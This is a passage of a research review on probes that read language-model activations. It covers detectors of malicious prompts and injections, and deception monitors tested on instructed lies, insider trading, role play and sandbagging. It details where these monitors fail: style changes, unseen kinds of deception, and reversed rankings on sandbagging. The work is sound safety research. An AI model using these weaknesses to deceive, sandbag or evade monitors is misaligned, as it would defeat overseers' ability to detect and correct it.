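The cross-validation score of 0.996 is less impressive than it looks. Based on the dataset sizes, a rule that ranked prompts only by the share of malicious prompts in their dataset would have an AUROC of about 0.97 on Fomin's benchmark. The rule that ranked X-rays by hospital did well for the same reason. Part of the 8.4-point gap for Llama may therefore come from an inflated cross-validation score.

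Recognising the dataset can't be the whole explanation. Jayavibhav and Qualifire each contain both malicious and harmless prompts, so recognising the dataset doesn't help a probe tell them apart, yet in-distribution accuracy was about 95%. Single-class datasets make shortcuts easy, but the probes also transferred badly to datasets containing both classes. On the five mixed datasets other than BIPIA, accuracy was on average 12.5 points lower under LODO than in cross-validation.

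The LODO score has the opposite problem, because mismatched score levels among the 17 probes can lower it. Take two held-out datasets of equal size, each half malicious:

| | Malicious prompts score | Harmless prompts score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | +3 | +1 | 1 |
| Dataset B | −1 | −3 | 1 |
| Both, pooled | | | 0.75 |

The malicious prompts from B score below the harmless ones from A, so a quarter of the pooled pairs are in the wrong order.

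Fomin's thresholds suggest that such offsets exist. The threshold with the best F1 was a predicted probability of 0.01 on Deepset and BIPIA, and 0.73 on Jayavibhav. BIPIA's threshold is low partly because almost all of its prompts are malicious, so flagging nearly everything gives a high F1. That doesn't explain Deepset's low threshold, because Deepset has a smaller share of malicious prompts than Jayavibhav.

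Within single mixed datasets, each scored by a single probe, AUROC ranged from 0.655 on BIPIA to 0.994 on SafeGuard. The probe ranked BIPIA prompts poorly, which changing the threshold can't fix. On Jayavibhav, F1 at the default threshold of 0.5 was less than one point below F1 at the best threshold, so a misplaced threshold doesn't explain the 25-point drop in accuracy. Fomin doesn't give matching cross-validation AUROCs for each dataset, which would show how much of the 8.4 points comes from worse ranking.

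### Dataset identity and coefficient retention

To find out what the probes relied on, Fomin used a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a network that rewrites activations as a much longer list of features, few of which are active at once. The SAE for Llama 3.1 8B has 131,072 features, of which about 47 are active at any token. Researchers can often guess what a feature responds to by looking at the texts that activate it most. One feature that contributed to detecting a jailbreak, for instance, seemed to respond to toxic role play.

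Fomin first trained a classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. It was right for 96.6% of prompts when it used SAE features and 89.1% when it used the last layer's raw activations. Always guessing the largest dataset would be right for 14%. A probe trained on these activations could therefore use dataset identity as a shortcut. But as with Liu and He's photographs, this doesn't prove that a classifier trained for another task does so.

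The second diagnostic, *coefficient retention*, comes closer to that question. Let w_j be the weight of feature j in a probe trained on all the datasets, and w_j^(−i) its weight when dataset i is left out. The retention of the feature is

r_j = min over i of w_j^(−i) / w_j

with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 2 set to 2. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is at most 0.5, which means that removing some single dataset at least halves its weight or reverses its sign. The table gives an example with invented weights. A positive weight counts towards "malicious".

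| Feature responds to | All datasets | Without Enron | Without LLMail | Without Mosscap | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email headers | −4.0 | +1.0 | −5.2 | −3.9 | 0 (from −0.25) |
| Requests to ignore safety rules | +3.0 | +3.1 | +2.7 | +2.4 | 0.80 |
| Secret passwords | +2.5 | +2.5 | +2.4 | +0.2 | 0.08 |

Of the 50 features with the largest weights in the Llama 3.1 8B probe, 14 (28%) had low retention. On Gemma 3 27B it was 22 (44%). Fomin divides the 14 into two kinds:

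- Eight are *pure dataset shortcuts*, which indicate the dataset itself, such as a feature for email formatting.
- Six are *context-dependent shortcuts*, which are active in several datasets and at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on harmless ones, but depend on a particular dataset for their weight. One of these kept only 3% of its weight without Jayavibhav.

A developer who checked only how often each feature is active in the two classes would miss the context-dependent kind.

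These counts depend heavily on the thresholds Fomin chose. The share of shortcuts among the top 50 features falls to 14% with a retention cutoff of 0.3 and rises to 56% with 0.7. Among the top 200 features, it is 43% at the usual cutoff. If a feature has to be active twice as often on malicious prompts to count as context-dependent, only one of the 14 qualifies.

A feature can also have low retention without being a shortcut. In the invented example, the feature for secret passwords gets its weight from Mosscap, whose prompts all share a system message that gives the model a password and forbids revealing it. The feature might only detect that message, or it might be a valid sign of an extraction attempt that happens to appear in just one training dataset. Retention would be low in both cases. Of the 14 flagged features, 11 depend on Mosscap or two other datasets that contain only attacks.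 Retention can also be low when two features respond to nearly the same thing, because removing a dataset can then shift weight from one to the other while the probe's predictions hardly change.

The direct test is to remove the flagged features. This lowered the average AUROC on the mixed datasets from 0.867 to 0.866. AUROC rose by 2.8 points on Deepset and fell by 2.4 points on Jayavibhav. Fomin suggests that other features made up for the missing ones, and explicitly does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap.

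This result is only weak evidence against shortcuts in general. With more than 131,000 features, many others can carry the same information about the dataset. The average also covers only the six mixed datasets and measures only ranking, so it would not show a change in false alarms on Enron. The result does rule out the simple explanation that a handful of identifiable features causes the drop.

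Fomin also uses retention to adjust explanations of individual verdicts. A feature's contribution to the score is its activation times its weight, and multiplying this by retention ranks dataset-dependent features lower. The adjustment changed the 20 most important features for 98.1% of the 1,000 prompts tested. Nobody has yet checked whether people find the adjusted explanations more accurate or useful.

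### Seven attempted repairs

Fomin tried seven standard methods for making classifiers less dependent on their training sources, six on Llama 3.1 8B and one on Gemma 3 27B.

| Method | What it does | Change under LODO |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Trains the network so that a second classifier can't identify the dataset | +0.4 points |
| Subspace projection | Deletes the directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
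| Reweighting by dataset size | Gives every dataset the same total weight | −1.0 |
| Reweighting by the square root of size | Does the same less strongly | −0.5 |
| Reweighting by category | Balances the types of attack | −0.8 |
| Class balancing | Balances malicious and harmless prompts | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Removing flagged SAE features (Gemma) | Sets the 22 low-retention features to zero | +0.7 |

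These changes appear to be in accuracy, so they aren't strictly comparable with the 8.4-point gap in AUROC, but none is large. Adversarial training was also unstable. In some runs it gained 13 points on BIPIA, and it lost 9 on Mosscap. Fomin tuned the methods only moderately and doesn't rule out better settings.

The reweighting methods were unlikely to work because, like group DRO, they can't add examples that the data lacks, such as harmless conversations about passwords.

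Subspace projection is the most informative failure. Fomin took the weights of a classifier that identifies the dataset and extracted the 16 directions, u₁ to u₁₆, that account for most of them. The method then removes each prompt's component along those directions before training the probe:

h′ = h − Σ (u_i·h) u_i

Removing these directions raised recall on LLMail by 21.4 points but lowered recall on InjecAgent by 34.4. Removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing (−0.02 points on average), so having fewer dimensions does not alone explain the loss. The loss suggests that the directions contained more than information about the source, since removing only that information should have done no harm.

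The reason seems to be that the same directions also help detect attacks. The 16 directions accounted for about 9.2% of the squared length of the original probe's weight vector, compared with the 0.4% (16/4,096) expected for 16 random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space. Fomin concludes that the information about datasets partly overlaps with the information about safety, and that a successful repair would have to separate them.

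Some overlap would exist even if the probe had learned exactly the right concept. AdvBench prompts are all malicious and Dolly prompts are all harmless, so deleting whatever distinguishes the two datasets also deletes signs of malice. DeGrave and colleagues warned of the same problem with COVID-19 X-rays. The overlap is therefore a good explanation of why projection failed, but not evidence that the original probe used shortcuts.

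### Attack types missing from training

A probe may fail on a held-out dataset because the training data contains nothing like it. For example, the probe caught only 55.8% of the jailbreaks in Yanismiraoui, a multilingual collection. To measure this effect, Fomin also left out whole categories at a time.

| Category left out | Accuracy, one dataset left out | Accuracy, whole category left out |
|---|---|---|
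| Harmful requests (AdvBench, HarmBench) | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks (WildJailbreak, Yanismiraoui) | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injections (BIPIA, InjecAgent, LLMail) | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless prompts (five datasets) | 94.2% | 90.5% |

Only the direct harmful requests became much harder to catch. AdvBench and HarmBench have similar activations, so the good LODO result on AdvBench probably depended heavily on the HarmBench prompts in training. For jailbreaks and injections, the other datasets in the same category had hardly helped. The probe's detection rate on LLMail's attacks even rose by 9.9 percentage points when Fomin also removed BIPIA and InjecAgent from training.

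Coverage explains some of the failures, but more datasets of the same type may not fix the others. Developers might group attacks by what the attacker wants, while the probe responds more to how the text looks. That would fit the results on indirect injections, which arrive in emails, code, tables and tool output.

Duplicates across datasets may instead make LODO somewhat understate the probe's false-positive rates on new harmless text. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts, all of them harmless, had exact copies in another dataset. When one harmless dataset is left out, copies of some of its prompts therefore remain in the training data.

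### Comparison with guard models and a judge

A probe with a LODO score of 0.912 could still be useful if the alternatives are worse. Fomin compared the Llama 3.1 8B probe with two of Meta's guard models, PromptGuard 2 and Llama Guard 3, and with Llama 3.1 8B itself used as a *judge*, a language model instructed to label each prompt safe or unsafe. For each comparison, Fomin set the probe's threshold so that its false-positive rate on the wholly harmless datasets matched the other method's. The table gives recall.

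| Type of attack | PromptGuard 2 | Probe at 0.4% FPR | Llama Guard 3 | Probe at 3.0% FPR | Judge | Probe at 4.4% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7% | 45.8% | 97.4% | 63.9% | 85.8% | 67.0% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 20.4% | 28.9% | 55.6% | 60.0% | 62.7% |
| Indirect injections | 37.3% | 20.5% | 27.4% | 60.4% | 7.1% | 64.9% |
| Injections in tool output | – | 24.3% | – | 87.9% | 21.5% | 94.5% |
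| Password extraction | 100.0% | 11.5% | 15.2% | 54.1% | 31.8% | 63.4% |

At the two higher false-positive rates, the probe was far better on injections, while Llama Guard 3 and the judge were better on plain harmful requests. At a rate of 0.4%, which a busy service might well need, the probe caught only about half as many indirect attacks as PromptGuard 2, although Fomin claims in the summary that the probe leads all three on such attacks.

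The guard models can't process tool descriptions, so they have no figures for injections in tool output. That row also depends on a single dataset, InjecAgent, where the Qwen3.5 2B probe detected none of the injections.

Llama Guard 3 scored low on injections partly because its developers trained it to recognise harmful content, and an injected instruction to forward an email may contain none. ProtectAI, which was built to detect injections, caught all the password attacks but none of the direct harmful requests. It would be a little unfair to call these misses failures of generalisation.

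The judge's results varied widely with its instructions. On a smaller set of indirect injections and harmless prompts, its recall ranged from 11.0% with a plain instruction to 93.0% when Fomin told it to act as a security analyst. With the analyst instruction, it also flagged 18.9% of the harmless prompts overall and 91.1% of BIPIA's harmless emails. With three worked examples in the instructions, the judge caught 46.0% of the injections at an FPR of 3.5%, while the probe caught 68.2% at 3.4%. The judge was small, so the comparison doesn't show how a stronger one would have done.

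### Class means and fitted boundaries

Sim and Park ran a similar test on the narrower problem of detecting whether a single prompt is unsafe, with no injections or tool output. They used seven benchmarks, leaving out one at a time, and tested nine language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. An ordinary probe on the best single layer averaged an AUROC of 0.941 in-distribution and 0.842 on the benchmark left out.

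The two figures are measured slightly differently. The in-distribution figure pools all seven benchmarks, so a probe can score higher by recognising prompts from a benchmark with many unsafe prompts. Sim and Park's leave-one-dataset-out figure averages the AUROCs of individual benchmarks, so it can't be affected by offsets between separately trained probes, which complicate Fomin's pooled score.

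They compared several ways of turning a layer's activations into a score. One is a fitted boundary, the logistic regression that most probes use. Another needs only the average activations of the unsafe and safe training prompts, μ_unsafe and μ_safe, and scores a prompt by which average it is closer to:

m = ‖h − μ_unsafe‖ − ‖h − μ_safe‖

A positive value means the prompt looks safe. A third method uses the distances to the nearest training prompts instead of the averages. Sim and Park computed each score at every layer, summarised the scores in 13 numbers, and trained a small final classifier on them. The table gives average AUROCs. The three hardest benchmarks are BeaverTails, ToxicChat and PKU-SafeRLHF, which Sim and Park had chosen in advance.

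| Score at each layer | In-distribution | Each of the seven left out | Each of the three hardest left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to class means | 0.883 | 0.874 | 0.837 |
| Fitted boundary | 0.950 | 0.882 | 0.825 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.942 | 0.874 | 0.789 |
| All three combined | 0.955 | 0.898 | 0.821 |

The class means performed worst in-distribution but best on the hardest new benchmarks, so a developer choosing a method by its in-distribution score would have rejected them.

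One plausible reason is that a fitted boundary takes account of how much the training prompts vary in each direction. If both classes have the same spread Σ and follow Gaussian distributions, the best weights are

w = Σ⁻¹(μ_unsafe − μ_safe)

The factor Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which the training prompts vary little, even if the two classes differ only slightly there. This separates the classes better on the training data. But if the small difference is peculiar to the training benchmarks, the probe relies heavily on a feature that is useless on other data. A probe that uses only the class means ignores the spread, so it depends mainly on large differences between the classes. It offers no protection against a shortcut that produces a large difference, as language did in the feature-strength experiments.

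Sim and Park's measurements fit this account. They divided the distance between the classes' average scores by the spread within the classes. From the training benchmarks to the hardest new ones, this ratio fell from 2.80 to 0.85 for the fitted boundary and from 1.05 to 0.96 for the class means. The fitted boundary's large advantage on familiar data did not carry over to the hardest new benchmarks, where the two methods were close.

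Class means beat the fitted boundary on new data by only 0.012 AUROC, and most of that advantage may come from one benchmark. Sim and Park report results by benchmark for a related method, which projects activations onto the line between the two means. That method clearly beat the fitted boundary on ToxicChat (0.877 against 0.799), barely beat it on PKU-SafeRLHF (0.906 against 0.900), and did worse on BeaverTails (0.733 against 0.767). Even class means are not good enough to use as they stand. At an FPR of 5%, they caught 37.5% of unsafe prompts on the hardest benchmarks, compared with 33.8% for the fitted boundary.

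Fomin, by contrast, found that a similar method did worse than logistic regression. A classifier based on distance to the class means averaged 76.0% LODO accuracy, compared with 81.8% for logistic regression. It was much worse on BIPIA (32.0% against 63.1%) and LLMail (34.0% against 71.4%), though better on all five harmless datasets. It evidently flagged fewer prompts than logistic regression, so a different threshold might have narrowed the difference. Unlike Sim and Park's method, it also accounts for the spread of the activations. Detecting an instruction hidden in a long email may also need a finer boundary than recognising a harmful question.

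### Sparse autoencoders and ordinary probes

Researchers had hoped that SAE features would make probes generalise better. If each feature stands for one concept, a probe that uses only a few relevant features should be less likely to learn peculiarities of its training data. In Fomin's results on Llama 3.1 8B, the SAE probe did worse than the raw-activation probe, with a pooled LODO AUROC of 0.838 compared with 0.912. On Gemma 3 27B, however, the SAE probe did better, with an average accuracy of 76.2% compared with 68.3%.

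Probes on raw activations also did better in a broader comparison. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 113 datasets, ranging from grammar tasks to identifying front-page headlines. SAE probes beat the best ordinary method on only 2.2% of them. For eight of the tasks, they also made or borrowed altered test sets, for instance by translating sentences or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on these too.

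Kantamneni and colleagues then tested whether shortcuts caused the drop in AUROC on the altered data. They had one language model describe the eight main features in a probe and another rank them by relevance to the task, then discarded the least relevant. On two of the three tasks they examined, using only the top-ranked feature improved AUROC on the altered data by 0.024 and 0.052, a small part of the drop. They conclude that spurious correlations were not the main problem.

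A feature can also fail because it covers only part of a concept. In one task, the probe had to detect whether a sentence mentioned a living room. A single SAE feature did this with an AUROC of 0.99, but fell to 0.64 on French translations because it activated on the English phrase and not at all on the French one. Inspecting the feature's description would not have flagged it as a shortcut, since it had the right topic.

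SAE features were more useful for finding faults in datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that a feature distinguishing ChatGPT's writing from people's with an AUROC of 0.82 responded mainly to punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. The researchers later found the same difference without an SAE by running an ordinary probe over a large body of text and looking at the tokens it scored highest.

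Cleaning the data in this way may help explain the best transfer result for an ordinary probe. In a March 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described probes for harmful requests on Gemma 2 9B. They trained the probes on HarmBench and Alpaca, much as Wang and colleagues did. Their test data included AdvBench, harmless requests that models often wrongly refuse, jailbreaks absent from training, and an internal collection of chats. The AUROC was 1.0 on held-out examples from the training datasets and 0.999 on the new data.

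SAE probes that used only a few features did nearly as well as ordinary probes in-distribution but noticeably worse on new data. The SAE seems to lose some of the relevant information. When the researchers rebuilt the activations from the SAE's features and trained an ordinary probe on the reconstruction, AUROC fell by about 0.002 in-distribution and by 0.04 to 0.05 on new data.

Several things could explain why this probe succeeded where Wang and colleagues' failed:

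- The researchers cleaned the data. An SAE feature for question marks had separated the classes well in an early version, because only Alpaca contained questions. They removed this and other differences in formatting before training.
- The harmless training examples included harmful text in a harmless setting, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. A probe that responds only to alarming words would get these wrong.
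- The new data may have been fairly similar to the old. Fomin found that AdvBench and HarmBench have similar activations, and recall on such requests fell sharply when neither was in the training data.
- The 0.999 is an AUROC, which a misplaced threshold can't lower, whereas Wang and colleagues reported accuracy at a fixed threshold.

Smith and colleagues say that without the cleaning their probes would presumably have learned the formatting differences and transferred less well. They don't report training a probe on the uncleaned data, which would have tested this directly.

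## Deception probes moved between kinds of deception

Unlike a probe for malicious prompts, which classifies text that someone else wrote, a deception probe classifies the model's own answers. The words of an answer may not reveal whether it is a lie. For example, "I do not know" is a lie if the model has the answer but honest if it doesn't. Researchers hope that the activations differ even when the words are the same. Training a probe requires examples of lying, and the easiest way to get them is to tell a model to lie.

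### From instructed lies to insider trading

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research tested how far a deception probe transfers in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe the training recipe in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. Each example pairs a short factual statement with an instruction to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one. The researchers insert the statement as if the model had written it, so the same words appear under both instructions. They also discard the last five tokens, so a sentence about the blue whale, for example, is cut off before it becomes true or false. The only systematic difference between the two classes is therefore the instruction.

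The probe had trained only on general facts, and the tests were quite different. In one, Llama 3.3 70B plays a trading bot that acts on an inside tip, and its manager then asks whether it had inside information. In another, the model sandbags a safety evaluation. AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. The insider trading and sandbagging scores are evidence of transfer, unlike the near-perfect scores of the harmful-prompt probes, which came from held-out parts of the training datasets. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) also classes both tests as out-of-distribution. It adds that logistic regression was the best of several methods at telling deceptive responses from transcripts unrelated to deception.

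The same recipe did much worse on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, where Natarajan and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.689 across ten datasets. It detected lies almost perfectly (0.984) in a game where the prompt tells the model to convince the user of something false. It was close to guessing on sandbagging (0.518), and on one part of MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie, it scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies more often than not (0.374). Probes trained on the test datasets themselves reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the examples are not hard to separate.

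The researchers trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, factual statements, layers and tokens to find out which choices matter. The wording of the two instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and no other factor explained more than 3%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the wording explained 71.0%. They then wrote pairs of instructions for particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. Choosing the best pair for each dataset raised the average AUROC to 0.797, but that choice required the test labels. A single pair chosen on a small validation set reached 0.721.

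A change of topic is a much weaker test than a change in the kind of deception. In *Rift* (2026), probes trained on lies about one subject detected lies about another with an AUROC of 1.0 in all six combinations. But all the lies came from the same prompt template, and the researchers acknowledge that the probe may have learned the template.

### Three kinds of deception on Gemma 3

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) measured transfer on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, using three datasets. In the first, "instructed lies", the model answers factual questions after being told either to be honest or to give a false answer. In the second, the model plays characters who deceive. The third contains answers that contradict what the model appears to believe. Probes tested on the kind of deception they were trained on had AUROCs between 0.982 and 1.0. The table gives the other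 results by model size.

| Trained on → tested on | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies → role play | 0.572 | 0.512 | 0.443 | 0.460 |
| Instructed lies → contradicted beliefs | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.753 | 0.147 |
| Role play → instructed lies | 0.567 | 0.874 | 0.859 | 0.774 |
| Role play → contradicted beliefs | 0.797 | 0.854 | 0.433 | 0.222 |
| Contradicted beliefs → instructed lies | 0.533 | 0.327 | 0.442 | 0.402 |
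| Contradicted beliefs → role play | 0.503 | 0.488 | 0.520 | 0.502 |

Training on role play gave the best transfer, though not to every dataset or on every model. The table's columns average 0.53, 0.55, 0.58 and 0.42, so transfer improved slightly up to 12B and then dropped. This isn't the steady decline we would expect if, as Kumar concludes, larger models represent the kinds of deception in increasingly separate ways. The AUROC of 0.147 means that something the probe relies on is present in both datasets but indicates the opposite label in the second. If the two datasets had separate, unrelated directions, the AUROC would be near 0.5.

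Poor transfer might also come from reading the activations at the wrong layer, since the layer that suits one kind of deception may not suit another. For the 12B and 27B models, Kumar therefore retrained each probe at the layer that worked best for the test dataset. Average transfer got slightly worse, falling from 0.711 to 0.663 on the 12B model and from 0.602 to 0.574 on the 27B model. (The starting averages ought to match the table, which gives 0.575 and 0.418, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.)

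This control is weaker than it seems, because the "best" layer was hardly better than its neighbours. On instructed lies, AUROC stayed above 0.996 at every layer past the first 30%. Kumar did not search for the layer that transfers best, and a layer with a slightly lower in-distribution score might have done much better on the other datasets.

### Successful and failed lies

Kumar's models often failed to lie when told to. Depending on the model, 29% to 41% of the responses labelled deceptive still contained the correct answer. Kumar kept these examples and scored them separately.

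| Model | AUROC, successful lies | AUROC, failed lies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.000 | 0.998 |

A probe that detected false statements should have given failed lies and honest answers similar scores, because both contain the same facts. Successful and failed lies both follow an instruction to lie, so the probe probably detects that instruction or its effect on the model. A probe that detected an intention to deceive would produce the same pattern, since a model could intend to lie and fail. Kumar considers the first explanation simpler and more likely but doesn't rule out the second.

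Two further results support the simpler explanation. A classifier that only counted words in the responses had an AUROC of about 0.48 to 0.56, so the wording hardly distinguished the classes. The probes also exceeded 0.98 within the first fifth of the layers, which is early for a judgement about honesty but not for a trace of the instruction. Kumar suspected this and excluded the first 30% of layers when choosing where to fit each probe. Removing everything that correlated with the model's uncertainty about its next word changed AUROC by at most 0.004, so the probes do not simply measure that uncertainty.

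The method for sorting the lies was crude. It counted a lie as successful if the response did not contain the exact wording of the expected answer. When the 4B model said, truthfully, that *South Pacific* is set during World War II, this was counted as a successful lie because the expected answer was "WWII". Such errors put some true answers among the successful lies, but they don't explain the high scores on the failed lies.

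Kumar suggests that such a probe could still monitor models operating under deceptive instructions. That would be useful if a third party had written and hidden the instructions, but less useful against a model that deceives without being told to, because there would be no instruction to detect. The training data used by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues has the same limitation, because the instruction determines the label. This makes their insider trading results more interesting, though the model playing the trading bot is also following a prompt.

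### Changes of style

In another experiment, Kumar added a sentence to the instructions asking the model to answer in a certain style, such as that of a pirate or a small child, and kept the instruction to be honest or give a false answer the same. Probes trained on plain instructed lies had an average AUROC across eight styles of 0.652 on the 1B model, 0.759 on 4B, 0.609 on 12B and 0.485 on 27B, which is about chance.

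Kumar then trained new probes on plain answers and answers in four of the styles (pirate, formal, robotic and poetic) and tested them on the other four (Shakespearean, childlike, slang and sarcastic). The average AUROC on these unseen styles was 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model. Kumar concludes that narrow training data caused the collapse, and that larger models are no harder to monitor.

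Most of the recovery on the 27B model came from changing the layer the probe read, from 27 in the first experiment to 34 in the second. The table shows what each change contributed.

| Probe | 4B | 27B |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, plain training, all eight styles | 0.759 | 0.485 |
| Second experiment, plain training, four unseen styles | 0.916 | 0.921 |
| Second experiment, four styles added to training, same unseen styles | 0.979 | 0.983 |

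At layer 34, a probe that had never trained on any style already scored 0.921. Adding styles to the training data raised that by 0.062, which is a real but modest gain, and most of it came from sarcasm and Shakespearean English. The layer evidently mattered far more, although both layers were nearly perfect on plain answers. (Results for the 4B model also differ between the two experiments, and Kumar gives no reason for that.)

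The repair makes the probe less sensitive to how an answer sounds. It doesn't show that the probe detects deception, because every deceptive test example still followed the same instruction to give a false answer. A probe that had learned to recognise this instruction under any style would score just as well. Kumar points this out and says settling the question would require examples of deception without an instruction to deceive. The paper also doesn't report whether the new probes transfer better to role play or contradicted beliefs, though this would have been easy to test.

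### Reversed rankings on five small models

Kumar could not build a sandbagging dataset, because almost no examples met the requirement that a model answer correctly when honest and incorrectly when sandbagging. A replication from August 2026 used Apollo's published sandbagging dataset instead. The researcher first recalculated Apollo's nine AUROCs from the released scores and got identical values. Then, for each of five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the researcher trained a probe on each of three Apollo datasets (role play, insider trading and sandbagging) and tested it on the other two.

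On held-out examples from the training dataset, the average AUROC of each model's probes was between 0.88 and 0.91. Over the 30 transfers between datasets, it was 0.468. Probes trained on role play did worst on sandbagging:

| Model | AUROC, role play → sandbagging |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.157 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.186 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.205 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.221 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.273 |

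The other 25 transfers average about 0.52. So there was little useful transfer between any of the datasets, and one combination was consistently backwards.

Reversing the scores would raise the five results to between 0.73 and 0.84, but a developer would need labelled examples of sandbagging to know that the scores were backwards. Reversing every probe would lower the AUROC in most cases, since only 11 of the 30 transfers were below 0.5. The correct sign can also differ between models for the same pair of datasets. In Kumar's results, the transfer from instructed lies to contradicted beliefs was backwards on three models but had an AUROC of 0.753 on the 12B model. A monitor in use would also encounter several kinds of deception, so a reversal that helps with one kind could hurt with another. Reversing Kumar's 27B probe would raise its AUROC on contradicted beliefs from 0.147 to 0.853 but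 lower it on instructed lies from 1 to 0.

The reversal may come from the format. Apollo's role-play data consists of free conversation, while the sandbagging data consists of multiple-choice answers. Within the sandbagging data, probes on all five models, including the one with 1 billion parameters, scored at least 0.99. Llama 3.3 70B had written the answers and these models only processed the text, so the probes could only use what a small model can recover from the prompt and response. The replication did not test which feature the probes used.

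These results don't contradict Apollo's, because the replication used much smaller models and did not train any probe on Apollo's pairs of instructions. Having the models process another model's text may also have hurt transfer. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) lists training on text that the model did not generate among the known reasons for poor transfer.

### Selecting principal components

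One explanation for such failures is that the model's activations contain a signal that transfers, but training on one dataset gives too much weight to other signals. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) examined this in Llama 3.1 8B. Probes were trained on role play and tested on sandbagging and two versions of the insider-trading scenario, called Report and Confirm.

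They first computed the *principal components* of the role-play activations. These are perpendicular directions in order of how much the activations vary along them, and the researchers kept the first 100. They then searched for a subset that transfers:

1. Start with no components.
2. Try adding each remaining component, train a probe on role play with the enlarged set, and measure its AUROC on the target dataset.
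3. Keep the component that helps most, and repeat until none adds more than 0.001.

The search stopped after 8 to 15 components on average, depending on the target. A probe that used only these components did nearly as well as one trained on the target itself. The role-play data could supply a good probe, then, if someone knew which components to use. But the search found them using labelled examples from the target dataset. Yoo and Skapars scored the result on other examples from that dataset, which prevents simple overfitting, but they call it an upper bound rather than an estimate of performance on new data.

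Simpler methods did not identify the right components. The components with the largest weights in the role-play probe transferred no better than the full set of activations. Those with the largest weights in a probe trained on the target also failed on sandbagging, scoring below chance. A component can separate the target's classes well and still hurt transfer if the role-play probe gives it the wrong sign.

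Their method without target labels uses a language model as a judge. For each component, the judge is given the eight highest-scoring and eight lowest-scoring role-play examples, describes the contrast between them, and rates how well it would generalise on a scale of 1 to 10. No component was rated above 6. The researchers kept the 19 that were rated 6 in two separate runs.

| Probe trained on role play | Insider trading (Report) | Sandbagging |
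|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen by the judge | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The judge's selection closed 78% of the gap between the first and last rows on insider trading, and 25% on sandbagging. On the other version of the insider-trading scenario, the ordinary probe already reached 0.874, so there was little room to improve. The insider-trading result is impressive for a method that needs no new labels, but a sandbagging detector with an AUROC of 0.662 would be of little use. These results all come from one model, one layer and one training dataset.

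Yoo and Skapars' starting figure of 0.606 for role play to sandbagging is hard to reconcile with the replication's 0.157. Both studies used Llama 3.1 8B, Apollo's datasets, logistic regression and the average activation over the response. They differed in at least two ways:

- Yoo and Skapars read layer 15 of 32, at which Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, had found the best transfer. The replication copied the relative depth that Apollo had used on the larger model, 27.5%, which is about layer 9.
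- Yoo and Skapars rescaled each dimension of the activations to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the role-play data, then applied the same rescaling to the test data. The description of the replication mentions no such step.

Subtracting the mean can't explain a reversed ranking, because for given weights it changes every score by the same amount. Dividing by the standard deviation can change which features the probe relies on. Logistic regression usually penalises large weights, so without rescaling it favours dimensions with a wide range of values. The choice of layer is a more likely cause, because it mattered so much in Kumar's style experiments, but neither study varied these choices one at a time. A figure for transfer "from role play to sandbagging" therefore depends on the particular probe as well as the two datasets.

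### One truth direction or several

Researchers disagree about whether deception probes have a single direction to find. Marks and Tegmark (2023) reported in *The Geometry of Truth* that language models represent true and false statements along a straight line in activation space, and that a probe trained on one set of statements works on others. Levinstein and Herrmann tested earlier truth probes on negated versions of their training statements and found that the probes often failed to reject the negation of a statement they had accepted, like "The sky is not blue" after "The sky is blue".

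Bürger and colleagues (2024) reconciled some of these findings by proposing that models represent truth in two dimensions. As a simplified example, suppose g is the part of the truth signal that is the same for affirmative and negated statements, and q is the part that reverses under negation. Measured from the average, a true affirmative statement then has activations g + q and a false one −(g + q), while a true negated statement has g − q and a false one −(g − q). By the same calculation as in the feature-strength experiments, a simple probe trained only on affirmative statements gives a true negated statement a score of |g|² − |q|². If q is larger than g, the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels q out and leaves g, which works for both.

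Ying and colleagues argue that both general and specific directions exist. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with statements whose truth depends on definitions, facts, logic, fiction or ethics. The probes transferred well among these five kinds and to most of the existing honesty tests, but failed on two new datasets, with an AUROC of about 0.55. One contains sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the other, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, and a *true* statement counts as the lie because the user expects a false one.

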